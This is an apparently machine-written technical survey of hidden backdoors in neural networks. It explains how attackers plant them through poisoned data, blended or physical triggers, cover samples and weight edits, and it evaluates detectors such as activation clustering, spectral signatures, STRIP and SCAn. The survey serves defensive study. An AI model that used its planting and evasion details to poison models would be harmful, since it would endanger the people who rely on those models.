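# Detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks

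## What a hidden backdoor is, and what a detector may be given

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, the training process or the finished weights, and the user often controls none of these. Many companies train on outside data, have a cloud provider do the training or download a finished model. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and work on detection followed soon after.

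The best-known early case is a road-sign classifier in *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They trained one clean network and one with a backdoor, whose trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. On ordinary images, the clean network had an average accuracy of 90.0% and the backdoored one 89.3%. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

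This network would have passed an ordinary acceptance test, in which the buyer runs it on a validation set (labelled images kept out of training) and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. None of those images carries the sticker, so the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately preserved, and a larger set of clean images would not help. The gap of 0.7 points reveals little either, because the buyer has no backdoor-free version of the network for comparison. Another backdoored network, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, even scored 90.2%, slightly above the backdoor-free one. Accuracy on individual classes could differ more: a network with a bomb sticker as its trigger recognised 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the backdoor-free network. But poor training could equally explain a drop like that.

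Poisoning meant to degrade a whole model is easier to notice than a hidden backdoor. It usually shows up in standard performance metrics, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

### The parts of a network

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple non-linear function φ to every result:

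aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The numbers aᵢ are the activations of layer i. Training fixes the weights and biases, whereas the activations change with every input.

The final layer turns the last activations into one raw score per class, the logit: z = Wa + b. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, or posteriors, which are positive and add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

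For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning" give posteriors of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network's answer is the class with the highest value.

Many detectors rely on a coarser division of the network. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a data-free detection method, splits a network into a feature extractor (the earlier layers, which turn an input into features) and a classifier part (the last few layers, which turn features into a class). According to the paper, the extractor of a backdoored network extracts features of the trigger as well as ordinary ones, and the classifier part gives the trigger features priority. A detector that focuses on the classifier part therefore depends less on what the trigger looks like in the image.

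The road-sign experiments provide some early support for this picture. In the last layer that scans the image for visual features, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. They could identify these neurons because they had the trigger and could compare images with and without it, which a defender normally cannot do.

### What makes a model backdoored

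Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, state two conditions that an effective backdoor must meet:

- On clean inputs, the accuracy of the backdoored model is about the same as that of an honestly trained one.
- On inputs with the trigger, the model gives the attacker's output with high probability.

The attack success rate measures the second condition. The tester adds the trigger to test inputs from every class except the attacker's target class, and calculates the share that the model assigns to the target class. The tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. In the yellow square example, the tester counts only stop signs, and the rate is 90.3%.

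The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to predict. A source class is one whose inputs the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. In the road-sign case, "stop" is the source class and "speed limit" is the target class.

A class-agnostic backdoor works on inputs of any class. A class-specific backdoor works only on inputs from chosen source classes, and the model classifies other inputs correctly even when they carry the trigger. In a face recognition example from Fu and colleagues, an attacker who wants to sell anyone a way past the system would choose a class-agnostic backdoor, while an attacker who wants to be the only person able to use it would choose a class-specific one, since the trigger is then useless to others who discover it.

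Class-specific backdoors can take more computation to detect. In a model with 100 classes, a search for a class-agnostic backdoor has 100 possible targets to examine. If the backdoor works on only one source class, and that could be any class, there are 9,900 ordered pairs of source and target. The link between trigger and target is also weaker in a class-specific backdoor, because the trigger alone does not determine the model's output.

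Some backdoors have no single target class, so a detector cannot find them by looking for one. Gu and colleagues also trained a road-sign network to give a randomly chosen wrong label whenever the yellow square appeared, and its accuracy on such images fell to 1.3%.

### Four questions for a defender

"Backdoor detection" covers several tasks, which arise at different moments and for different people.

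Is this data set poisoned? A company that trains its own model can ask this before or after training, and discard the suspect examples.

The operator of a deployed model can check each input for a trigger as it arrives. But as Fu and colleagues point out, this means putting a model into service before knowing whether it is safe, which may be unacceptable in a self-driving car.

A buyer or a platform can ask whether a model is backdoored before anyone uses it, without waiting for an attacker to reveal the trigger.

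In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) regard the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which began work in 2020. Its organisers found that repairing a model could weaken a backdoor but gave no assurance that the model was clean afterwards. Repair also makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and it has no benefit if the model was clean to begin with.

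The discussion below is mainly about detecting whether a finished model is backdoored. TrojAI prioritised the same question because many organisations obtain models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. A detector may answer only yes or no, or it may also name the target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) treats these as separate goals, and a method can correctly flag a backdoored model while naming the wrong class.

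### What the defender holds

How hard it is to detect a backdoor depends on what the defender has. Defenders are usually described as having white-box access, which includes the model's weights and activations, or black-box access, which is limited to its answers. These terms don't cover other resources that matter as much, especially clean examples and other models for comparison.

| What the defender holds | A defender in this position | What it allows |
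|---|---|---|
| Training data | A company that trained its own model on bought data | Searching the data for poisoned examples, besides inspecting the model |
| Weights and a few clean examples | A firm that outsourced the training and kept some test images | Recording activations on known inputs; searching for a change to those inputs that acts like a trigger |
| Weights only | A model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face | Examining the weights; feeding artificial inputs or features through the network |
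| Answers only | A customer of an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns answers | Sending inputs and comparing the answers |
| Reference models (known to be clean or backdoored), in addition to one of the above | A test laboratory that can train many models of its own | Training a detector, or setting the threshold at which it raises an alarm |

A platform that hosts third-party models often has no trusted set of clean examples. According to Fu and colleagues, third parties frequently upload models without any validation data, and substitutes are hard to collect for privacy-sensitive tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, nevertheless assumes under every threat model that the defender has such a set.

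Weights-only detectors differ in the access they need. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) requires the network's structure and the parameters of its last layer, but no images or graphics processors. The method based on head random probing does not read the parameters. It sends numbers directly into the head, the closing part of the network, and records the logits that come out. This requires more than black-box access, because an API customer can submit only whole inputs and cannot feed numbers into the middle of the network.

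Even detectors that see only a model's answers can receive quite different amounts of information. The defender in *ArcGen* (2025) receives a probability for every class, knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on, and trains clean and backdoored models for comparison. In *STEP* (2026), a method for audio models, the defender sees one predicted label per query and no confidence score.

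*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) places a person who has downloaded a language model in the same group, on the grounds that such a person can typically only prompt it and watch the responses. If the model is open-weight, this defender does have the weights but lacks the means to use them for detection.

Readers can easily overlook a detector's reference models, which are other models its designers used to decide which score counts as suspicious. Even a data-free detector, which needs no real or substitute examples to inspect a given model, may have been designed using dozens or hundreds of them. TrojAI gave its participants 1,000 such models in its first round, in June 2020, but only 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. According to NIST, methods that train a classifier on whole models can need thousands of "shadow models", which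 the defender trains only for this purpose. NIST considers having to train so many models a limitation of the approach.

### How to measure a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, and the user flags every model above some threshold. Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags wrongly:

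true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TP is the number of backdoored models the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of clean models it flags, and TN is the number it passes.

A lower threshold raises both rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

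The TrojAI organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Reese and colleagues recount that the teams then spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, although their yes-or-no verdicts were often already correct. The organisers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

False positives were a major issue throughout the programme, partly because a clean model can resemble a backdoored one. A badly trained network may repeatedly misclassify one category. Networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to produce a wrong answer, and a small patch on an image can be either an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. Some networks learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, which an attacker may be able to exploit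 even though nobody planted it. A detector that flags such a network has found a real weakness, but the result is counted as a false positive.

False alarms matter more when backdoored models are rarer. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so about 2% of the 5,090 flagged models are backdoored. If half of the models were backdoored, about 95% of the models the same detector flags would be backdoored.

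Benchmarks are usually much closer to the second situation. About half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI team built contained a trojan. Outside the laboratory, the proportion is unknown and could well be below one in 1,000. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of their detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks.

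The detector in the example is useful as a first filter before a slower examination. A flagged model is about 19 times as likely to be backdoored as a model picked at random, and only about 1 in 19,000 of the models that pass is backdoored. But a flag alone is far too weak a reason to remove somebody's model from a platform.

The number of models to check makes this worse. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions a security scanner that had examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face. If nearly all of these were clean, a 5% false-positive rate would produce more than 220,000 false alarms.

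If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. ROC-AUC is a poor measure of performance at that rate, because it averages over the whole curve and a platform can use only the extreme left end. A rate that low is also hard to measure. The hidden test set in TrojAI's first round held 100 models, and if half of them were clean, a single false alarm would have put the measured rate at 2%.

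## How backdoors are planted, from 2017 onwards

Researchers create the backdoored models in such benchmarks by planting backdoors with published methods. The methods differ in whether the attacker controls the training data, the training process or the finished weights.

An attacker who controls only the data adds examples to the training set and leaves the training to the victim. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes such an attacker, perhaps a member of a company's data collection team, who knows neither the network's structure nor the other training examples and can slip in only a few dozen images.

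An attacker who runs the training can also change settings such as the learning rate and rewrite the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Gu and colleagues considered an outside contractor who receives a description of the network from the user and returns the trained weights. Because the user has fixed the structure, the contractor cannot add a second network that detects the trigger, and the backdoor has to fit into the same weights as the ordinary task.

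An attacker who controls only the finished weights alters a model that someone else has trained, either before it reaches the user or while it is running.

How a backdoor was planted determines what evidence exists for detecting it. A company that holds poisoned data can search that data for the poisoned examples. If a contractor did the training, the poisoned examples may never leave the contractor's computers, and if the attacker edited finished weights, there may be no poisoned examples. The model is the only evidence that exists in every case, which is a reason to inspect it even when the training data look clean.

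### BadNets and the patch

Although Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to control the whole training process, they planted their backdoors mainly through the data. They copied some training images, put the trigger on the copies, changed the labels and trained on everything together. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* gives the formula for adding a patch:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

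Here x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so pixels where m is 1 take the pattern's values and the rest keep their own. In a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 patch replaces 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

The reason this works lies in what training minimises. Guo and colleagues split the total loss into one sum over the clean examples and another over the poisoned ones. If M(x) is the network's output, y the correct label and t the target class, the total is:

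Σ L(M(x), y) + Σ L(M(x′), t)

In the road-sign case, clean stop signs are labeled "stop" and poisoned ones are labeled "speed limit". The two groups look alike except for the yellow square, so the network can make both sums small only by using the square to tell them apart.

The same thing is visible in the final layer. According to a derivation in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, each training step moves the target class's weights in the direction of f(x′) by an amount proportional to 1 − pₜ, where f(x′) is the features that this layer receives from a poisoned image and pₜ is the posterior probability of the target class. Early in training, pₜ is small and the steps are large. As the network learns to give the attacker's label, the steps shrink towards zero.

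Poisoned stop signs therefore strengthen the link between everything they contain and "speed limit", including the ordinary features of a stop sign. Clean stop signs work against this for the features that all stop signs share. Nothing in the clean data works against it for the yellow square, so that link remains. (The earlier layers change at the same time, so this is a simplified account.)

The backdoored network classified 94.2% of stop signs with a bomb sticker as "speed limit", compared with 93.7% of those with a flower and 90.3% of those with a yellow square. The stickers' effect on legibility explains only a small part of this, because the honestly trained network still classified 82.0% of signs with a yellow square correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without one.

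Gu and colleagues' attack worked even better on handwritten digits. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target digit, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Every network gave the attacker's label on more than 99.9% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also trained networks to read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. This is an all-to-all backdoor, another kind without a single target class.

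The backdoor can also survive when a user adapts the network to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a US road-sign network with a backdoor, kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built the same way from a US network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The final layer of the first Swedish network was trained only on clean images, so a detector that examines just that layer could easily miss the backdoor.

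### Other kinds of trigger

A patch is the easiest trigger for most detectors to find because it is small, looks the same every time and usually sits in one place. Each of the following triggers lacks at least one of these properties.

Chen and colleagues mixed a whole picture faintly into each image:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The pattern k can be any image, and the experiments used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. α sets the pattern's strength. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 170. This is the patch formula with a mask equal to α everywhere. Because the trigger covers the whole image, a method that tries to locate it and cut it out finds no separate region to remove, and a search that favours small triggers is biased against finding it. Fu and colleagues found blended patterns harder to detect than patches. They suggest this is also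 because a patch affects few neurons in the later layers, so those neurons need a strong link to the target class, whereas a blended pattern can spread its effect over many.

A trigger can also be a physical object. Chen and colleagues used glasses, which an attacker can wear in front of a camera, and tested them on face recognition with 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. When the training data included 57 poisoned images showing a pair of purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Worn glasses shift and tilt from one photograph to the next, so a detector can't assume that the trigger always covers the same pixels.

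Fifty-seven images are less than 0.01% of that data set, but all of them carry the target person's label. The average person in the data has about 470 images, so for an average target, roughly one image in nine would be poisoned. Searching the data person by person is therefore much more likely to reveal the poisoned images than searching the whole set as a single pool.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned images, because the backdoor responded to a single photograph and slightly altered versions of it. Such a backdoor has no pattern that an attacker could transfer to other people's faces, so a detector that looks for a change with the same effect on many different images cannot find it.

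Fu and colleagues distinguish such fixed patterns from triggers that depend on the content of the image, such as a photo filter that gives colour pictures a vintage look. The filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original value, so adding a single pattern to all images can't reproduce it. This is a problem for methods that describe a trigger as a mask plus a pattern.

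An attacker who uses a natural trigger does not need to edit the image. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a network recognises sheep correctly but labels a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf. Checking inputs for signs of manipulation cannot reveal this backdoor, because the photograph is genuine. The backdoor is also hard for a detector to distinguish from an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, because the two may differ only in intention.

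Composite triggers combine ordinary features of two or more classes. A network may handle cars and frogs normally but give the attacker's label to an image that contains both. Fu and colleagues built such images by joining halves of two pictures. Some detectors look for a feature that the ordinary task doesn't use. A composite trigger may not create one, since the network has to recognise cars and frogs anyway. Testing clean images of each class separately doesn't reveal the backdoor either.

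Most backdoors use one trigger for all images, but some use a different one for each. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* cites two of these input-dependent attacks, from 2020 and 2021. A defender who reconstructs the trigger for one image learns little about the triggers for other images. This undermines defenses that take a few clean images and search for a single change that sends them all to the same class.

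Clean-label poisoning can be combined with various triggers. As Guo and colleagues define it, the attacker supplies training images but has no say over their labels, which the legitimate trainer assigns. Because the poisoned images have correct labels, a check for mislabelled examples will miss them. The weight update described above suggests why clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. If the network already recognises an image from its ordinary features, pₜ is close to 1 and the example teaches it little about the trigger.

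These examples all concern images. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase, and the output the attacker wants can be a whole text instead of a class.

### Class-specific backdoors and cover samples

To plant a class-specific backdoor, an attacker relabels triggered images from the source class only. The network may still learn the simpler rule that the trigger means the target class, whatever else is in the picture. According to Fu and colleagues, the attacker therefore also needs cover samples, which are images from classes other than the source and the target, with the trigger added and the correct label kept.

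In the road-sign example, cover samples would be warning signs with a yellow square and the label "warning". A network that responded to the square alone would misclassify them, so its loss would be lower if it responded to the square only when the features of a stop sign were also present.

Fu and colleagues measure the amount of poisoning relative to the images that an attacker could use. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. With one source class and a relative poison ratio of 0.5, the number of triggered images with a changed label is:

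1 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500

This is 5% of the 50,000 training images. The cover samples are additional, since they belong to other classes. For class-agnostic backdoors, Fu and colleagues use an absolute ratio, which counts triggered images as a share of the entire data set. They set it to 0.2, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. In this case, a relative ratio of 0.5 means a quarter as many relabelled images as an absolute ratio of 0.2.

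Class-specific backdoors, which need features of a source class as well as the trigger, are difficult for detectors designed for triggers that override everything else in an image. Some of these detectors search for one change that sends any input to the target class, but a class-specific backdoor need not respond to such a change. Others heavily disturb an incoming image and check whether the predicted label stays the same. This works best when the trigger alone decides the label, because the disturbance can also destroy the source-class features that a class-specific backdoor needs.

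Models used to test detectors are often trained on far more poisoned data than an attacker would need. In the class-agnostic case, the 10,000 poisoned images make up two thirds of all images labelled as the target class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* uses a standard poison rate of 10% for its benchmark. Gu and colleagues found that their digit backdoor still worked at that rate, and Chen and colleagues needed less than a thousandth of it. Heavy poisoning gives the network more examples linking the trigger to the target, so a detector that does well on such models may do worse on lightly poisoned ones.

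### Changing the weights after training

In 2017, Gu and colleagues edited a network's weights directly. Before adapting their backdoored US traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, they strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger. In one version, this lowered the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the attack easier to notice.

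Later attacks can insert a complete backdoor in this way, without any training data. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* cites one that took 73.3 milliseconds on a model with 200 classes. It compares this with a recent detector that needs more than five hours for a model of that size, about 245,000 times as long.

A user who downloads a model only needs to finish checking it before putting it into service, whether the attacker took milliseconds or weeks to plant the backdoor. Speed matters more to a platform that receives thousands of updated models. It also matters when an attacker changes weights in the memory of a running system, because a check before deployment happens too early to catch the change.

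An operator who kept a trusted copy of the weights can compare it with the current version. Someone who received the model only after the change has nothing to compare it with, so they must look for the backdoor in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

### What the trigger does to the features

Despite their differences, these attacks all have to change what the network computes when the trigger is present. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* describes this as a shift in the features that reach the final layer:

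f(x′) = f(x) + d

Here f(x) is the feature vector of the clean image, f(x′) is that of the same image with the trigger, and d is the difference. Any edit to an image produces some d, so a difference alone is not evidence of a backdoor. The formula is useful when d is large and points in a similar direction for many images.

How large d must be depends on the final layer. If wₜ and wⱼ are the weights for the target class and some other class j, the trigger changes the gap between their logits by:

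(wₜ − wⱼ) · d

The biases cancel because they are the same with and without the trigger. Suppose the network gives a clean stop sign a logit of 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". The shift has to close a gap of 3, so the product must be greater than 3 for the network to answer "speed limit".

Many detectors look for signs of this shift. If the defender has triggered images and plots their features, those images may form a separate group. The target class may also have unusually large weights in the final layer, which the defender can check without any images.

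Some attacks keep d small. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* cites a 2023 attack designed to prevent triggered and clean images from forming separate groups. Whether the groups separate also depends on the network, not just the trigger. In plots of CIFAR-10 models in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, a blended pattern produced separate groups in a ResNet-18 network but overlapping ones in a GoogLeNet network. Such plots reduce hundreds of features to two dimensions, so groups that overlap in a plot may still differ in the full set of features.

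For the backdoor to work, d cannot be zero, because the final layer would then receive the same input with and without the trigger. If the length of d halves, the difference between the weights has to double in that direction to move the logits by the same amount. Otherwise, clean images have to start closer to the target class, for example because its bias is higher. But a higher bias favours the target class on every input, which could reduce the model's accuracy on clean images.

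## 2018 to 2021: finding poisoned examples and triggered inputs

A company that trains its own model on outside data can look for the feature shift directly by running every training example through the finished network and recording the features. Two teams proposed this in 2018. Both assumed that the clean and poisoned examples labelled as the target class form two separate groups inside the network. In the road-sign case, the network labels a clean image as a speed-limit sign because of the features of a speed-limit sign, but it gives a poisoned image the same label because of the features of a stop sign and a sticker.

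### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the two groups as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run all the training examples through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class and reduce each example to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions.
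4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and moves them until every example belongs to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

They tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering correctly labeled 99.97% of the images as clean or poisoned. For the signs and reviews, it was 100% accurate. Clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 58.6% accurate, below the 90% a defender would get by calling every image clean. With a third of each class poisoned, raw pixels reached 90.8%, so using the network's features helped more when fewer images were poisoned.

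The last step is harder, because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways of telling poisoned classes from clean ones. One is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. Classes with 15% poison split about 85 to 15, while clean classes split more evenly, with 70 to 30 the most uneven. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison.

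The most reliable way to check whether a cluster was poisoned was to train a new network without it and have that network classify the removed examples. The network should give most clean examples the label they had in the training data, and most poisoned examples the label of their source class. The defender divides the number of examples that keep their label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Each check requires another training run.

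The method still worked when a class contained varied inputs. When the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, accuracy was still 99.9%. They attribute this to the network having to learn to tell a 4 from the merged class, but not a 7 from an 8.

The size comparison works only if poisoned examples are a minority of their class. In the heavily poisoned benchmark models described earlier, they make up two thirds of the target class, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one.

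### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector R̂ from every example's feature vector R(xᵢ). They then find the top singular vector v, which is the direction of unit length along which the centred features spread the most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

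τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

Finally, they remove the examples with the highest scores and train the network again from scratch.

Suppose a class has four clean examples with features (1, 3), (3, 3), (2, 5) and (2, 1), and a poisoned one at (7, 3). The average is (3, 3). Subtracting it gives (−2, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) for the clean examples and (4, 0) for the poisoned one. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 22, the squares of the second add up to 8, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 0, so v is (1, 0). The clean examples score 4, 0, 1 and 1, and the poisoned one scores 16.

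The method fails if the clean examples vary more in some other direction. Suppose (2, 5) and (2, 1) were instead (2, 8) and (2, −2). The average stays the same, but the squared vertical distances from it now add up to 50, so v becomes vertical. The two moved examples score 25 each and the poisoned one scores 0, so the defender would remove clean examples and keep the poisoned one.

Tran and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the two groups are far enough apart. If ε is the share of poisoned examples in the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that:

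‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two μ are the groups' average features. There is then a threshold that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall below. This guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%, though the method can work at smaller distances. Low shares of poison are realistic. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisits the method for models of program code, reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

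Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, using a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. They then removed 1.5 times as many images as they had added. In most runs, at most one poisoned image survived. In the worst run, 57 of 250 survived, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data gave the attacker's label to 1.2% of the same images. The runs with the most survivors were generally those where the network had learned the backdoor least well, which fits the idea that poisoned and clean images separate because the network learns the trigger.

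The defender has to guess the amount of poison in advance. Guo and colleagues also point out that the method cleans a data set without determining whether it was poisoned. As written, the method removes examples from every class. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images would discard 750 images from each of ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images would be clean.

### STRIP: checking inputs as they arrive

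An operator without training data can still check the inputs to a running model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on a class-agnostic trigger determining the label whatever else the image contains. It blends each incoming image with N clean images and runs the blends through the network. The predictions should vary when a clean 8 is blended with other digits, but an 8 with a trigger should still get the attacker's label every time.

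They measure this uncertainty by entropy. If yₙᵢ is the posterior of class i for the n-th blend, then:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

A blend contributes 0 if the network classifies it with complete certainty, 1 if the probability is split evenly between two classes, and about 3.3 if it is split evenly among ten. An average near zero is suspicious. The formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction, not whether the label changes between blends, so a clean image whose blends all got different labels with high confidence would also look suspicious.

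To set the threshold, the operator computes H for some clean images and picks the value that, say, 1% of them fall below. With this setting and 100 blends per image, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. On handwritten digits, it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% with a small square. It also worked when a faint Hello Kitty picture covered the whole image, since the method doesn't need to locate the trigger. But the margin was small, as the lowest entropy of a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest of a triggered one was 0.0024.

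Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check then took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the added time. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a camera that delivers 30 images a second would set off 18 a minute on average.

Gao and colleagues also tried an attack designed to give clean and triggered images similar entropy. It did so, but it also raised the entropy of clean images from its usual level of about 1.1 to above 3, so an operator who checked clean images would notice something was wrong.

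### Class-specific backdoors and SCAn

Activation clustering and STRIP both work best when the trigger dominates what the network computes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured this dominance by putting the trigger on random pictures that belonged to no class. Networks with a class-agnostic backdoor assigned at least 98.7% of these pictures to the target class. In a network with a class-specific backdoor, the features also depend on the source class. The clean and poisoned images in the target class of such a network overlapped when Tang and colleagues plotted their features in two dimensions.

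Their own detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), uses information from all classes to examine each one. It treats a feature vector as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

The identity μ is what the images in a class share, such as the features of one person's face, and the variation e is what differs between them, such as pose or expression. SCAn assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class. A class with poisoned images then has two identities, while a clean class has one.

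The defender first estimates from a small clean set how features normally vary, which gives a covariance matrix S. For each class in the training data, the defender then fits one centre μ, and separately two centres μ₁ and μ₂, with each example assigned to one of the two. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fits:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

Here μⱼ is the centre the example belongs to. J is how much the second centre reduces the squared distances, measured relative to normal variation. A second centre improves the fit for any class, so SCAn flags only classes whose J is far from the median across all classes.

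Using the matrix S would fix the failure in the example above. The clean examples there have a standard deviation of about 3.5 vertically but only 0.7 horizontally, and the poisoned example is 5 units to the right of their average, or about seven horizontal standard deviations. A defender who knows from other data that vertical spread is normal would no longer be misled by it.

Tang and colleagues compared how well the methods check training data, using 1,376 GTSRB models and 320 CIFAR-10 models for each type of backdoor, and how well they check live inputs, using 4,000 images. The table gives the false-positive rates at a true-positive rate of 95%, calculated over classes for training data and over images for live inputs.

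| Method | GTSRB, class-agnostic | GTSRB, class-specific | CIFAR-10, class-agnostic | CIFAR-10, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (training data) | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn (training data) | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| STRIP (live inputs) | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn (live inputs) | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |

STRIP does badly on class-specific backdoors because blending also damages the source-class features, which makes the network's predictions uncertain for triggered images too. It may do better on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has only ten classes, so more of the overlaid images come from the source class. Even when Tang and colleagues overlaid only source-class images, which a real operator would not know to do, the false-positive rate was 54.2% on GTSRB and 11.3% on CIFAR-10.

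SCAn's designers ran these comparisons themselves, using their own version of activation clustering. They also argue that spectral signatures fail in the same way, but give no figures. SCAn's false alarm rate of 0.15% is per class, so the rate for a whole data set is higher. If errors are independent, about 6% of clean data sets with 43 classes would produce at least one false alarm.

SCAn also needs clean data, though not much. It still worked when the clean set was 0.3% the size of the whole data set, or when up to 17% of its images were contaminated. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes once the data contained eight or more triggers with different targets. It can't work if more than half of the classes are infected, because the median is then an infected class. On live inputs, it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered images, so the first ones get through.

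### When the two groups overlap

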